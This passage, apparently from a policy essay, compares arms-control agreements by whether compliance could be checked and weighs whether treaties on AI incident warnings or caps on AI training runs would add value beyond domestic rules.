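| No | No | No | Paris Call, on sharing warnings | No known warnings |

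These are single examples, and someone else could pick others. The two weapons bans differ mainly in whether anyone could check compliance, and the one with inspections worked while the other failed badly. The audit protocol did well without being a treaty. The 1991 pledges fit this pattern less well, because both sides carried out much of a demanding promise that neither could check, but the Cold War was ending and both wanted to get rid of the weapons anyway.

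Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, coded nearly 200 treaties for how they provide information about what their members do, on the premise that a lack of such information is often a major barrier to cooperation. Hoffman and colleagues, however, found no benefit from transparency provisions. The premise could still be true, because information may be useful mainly to people who can act on it, such as port inspectors who could detain a tanker or American regulators who could delist a company.

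A treaty on sharing warnings about AI incidents would add little until governments can make their own developers report them. A treaty could add more to a cap on training, because legislatures would have to approve the treaty and a later president would find it harder to drop quietly. But a cap would be the most demanding promise and the hardest to check without exposing secrets, and ratification doesn't help with either problem.
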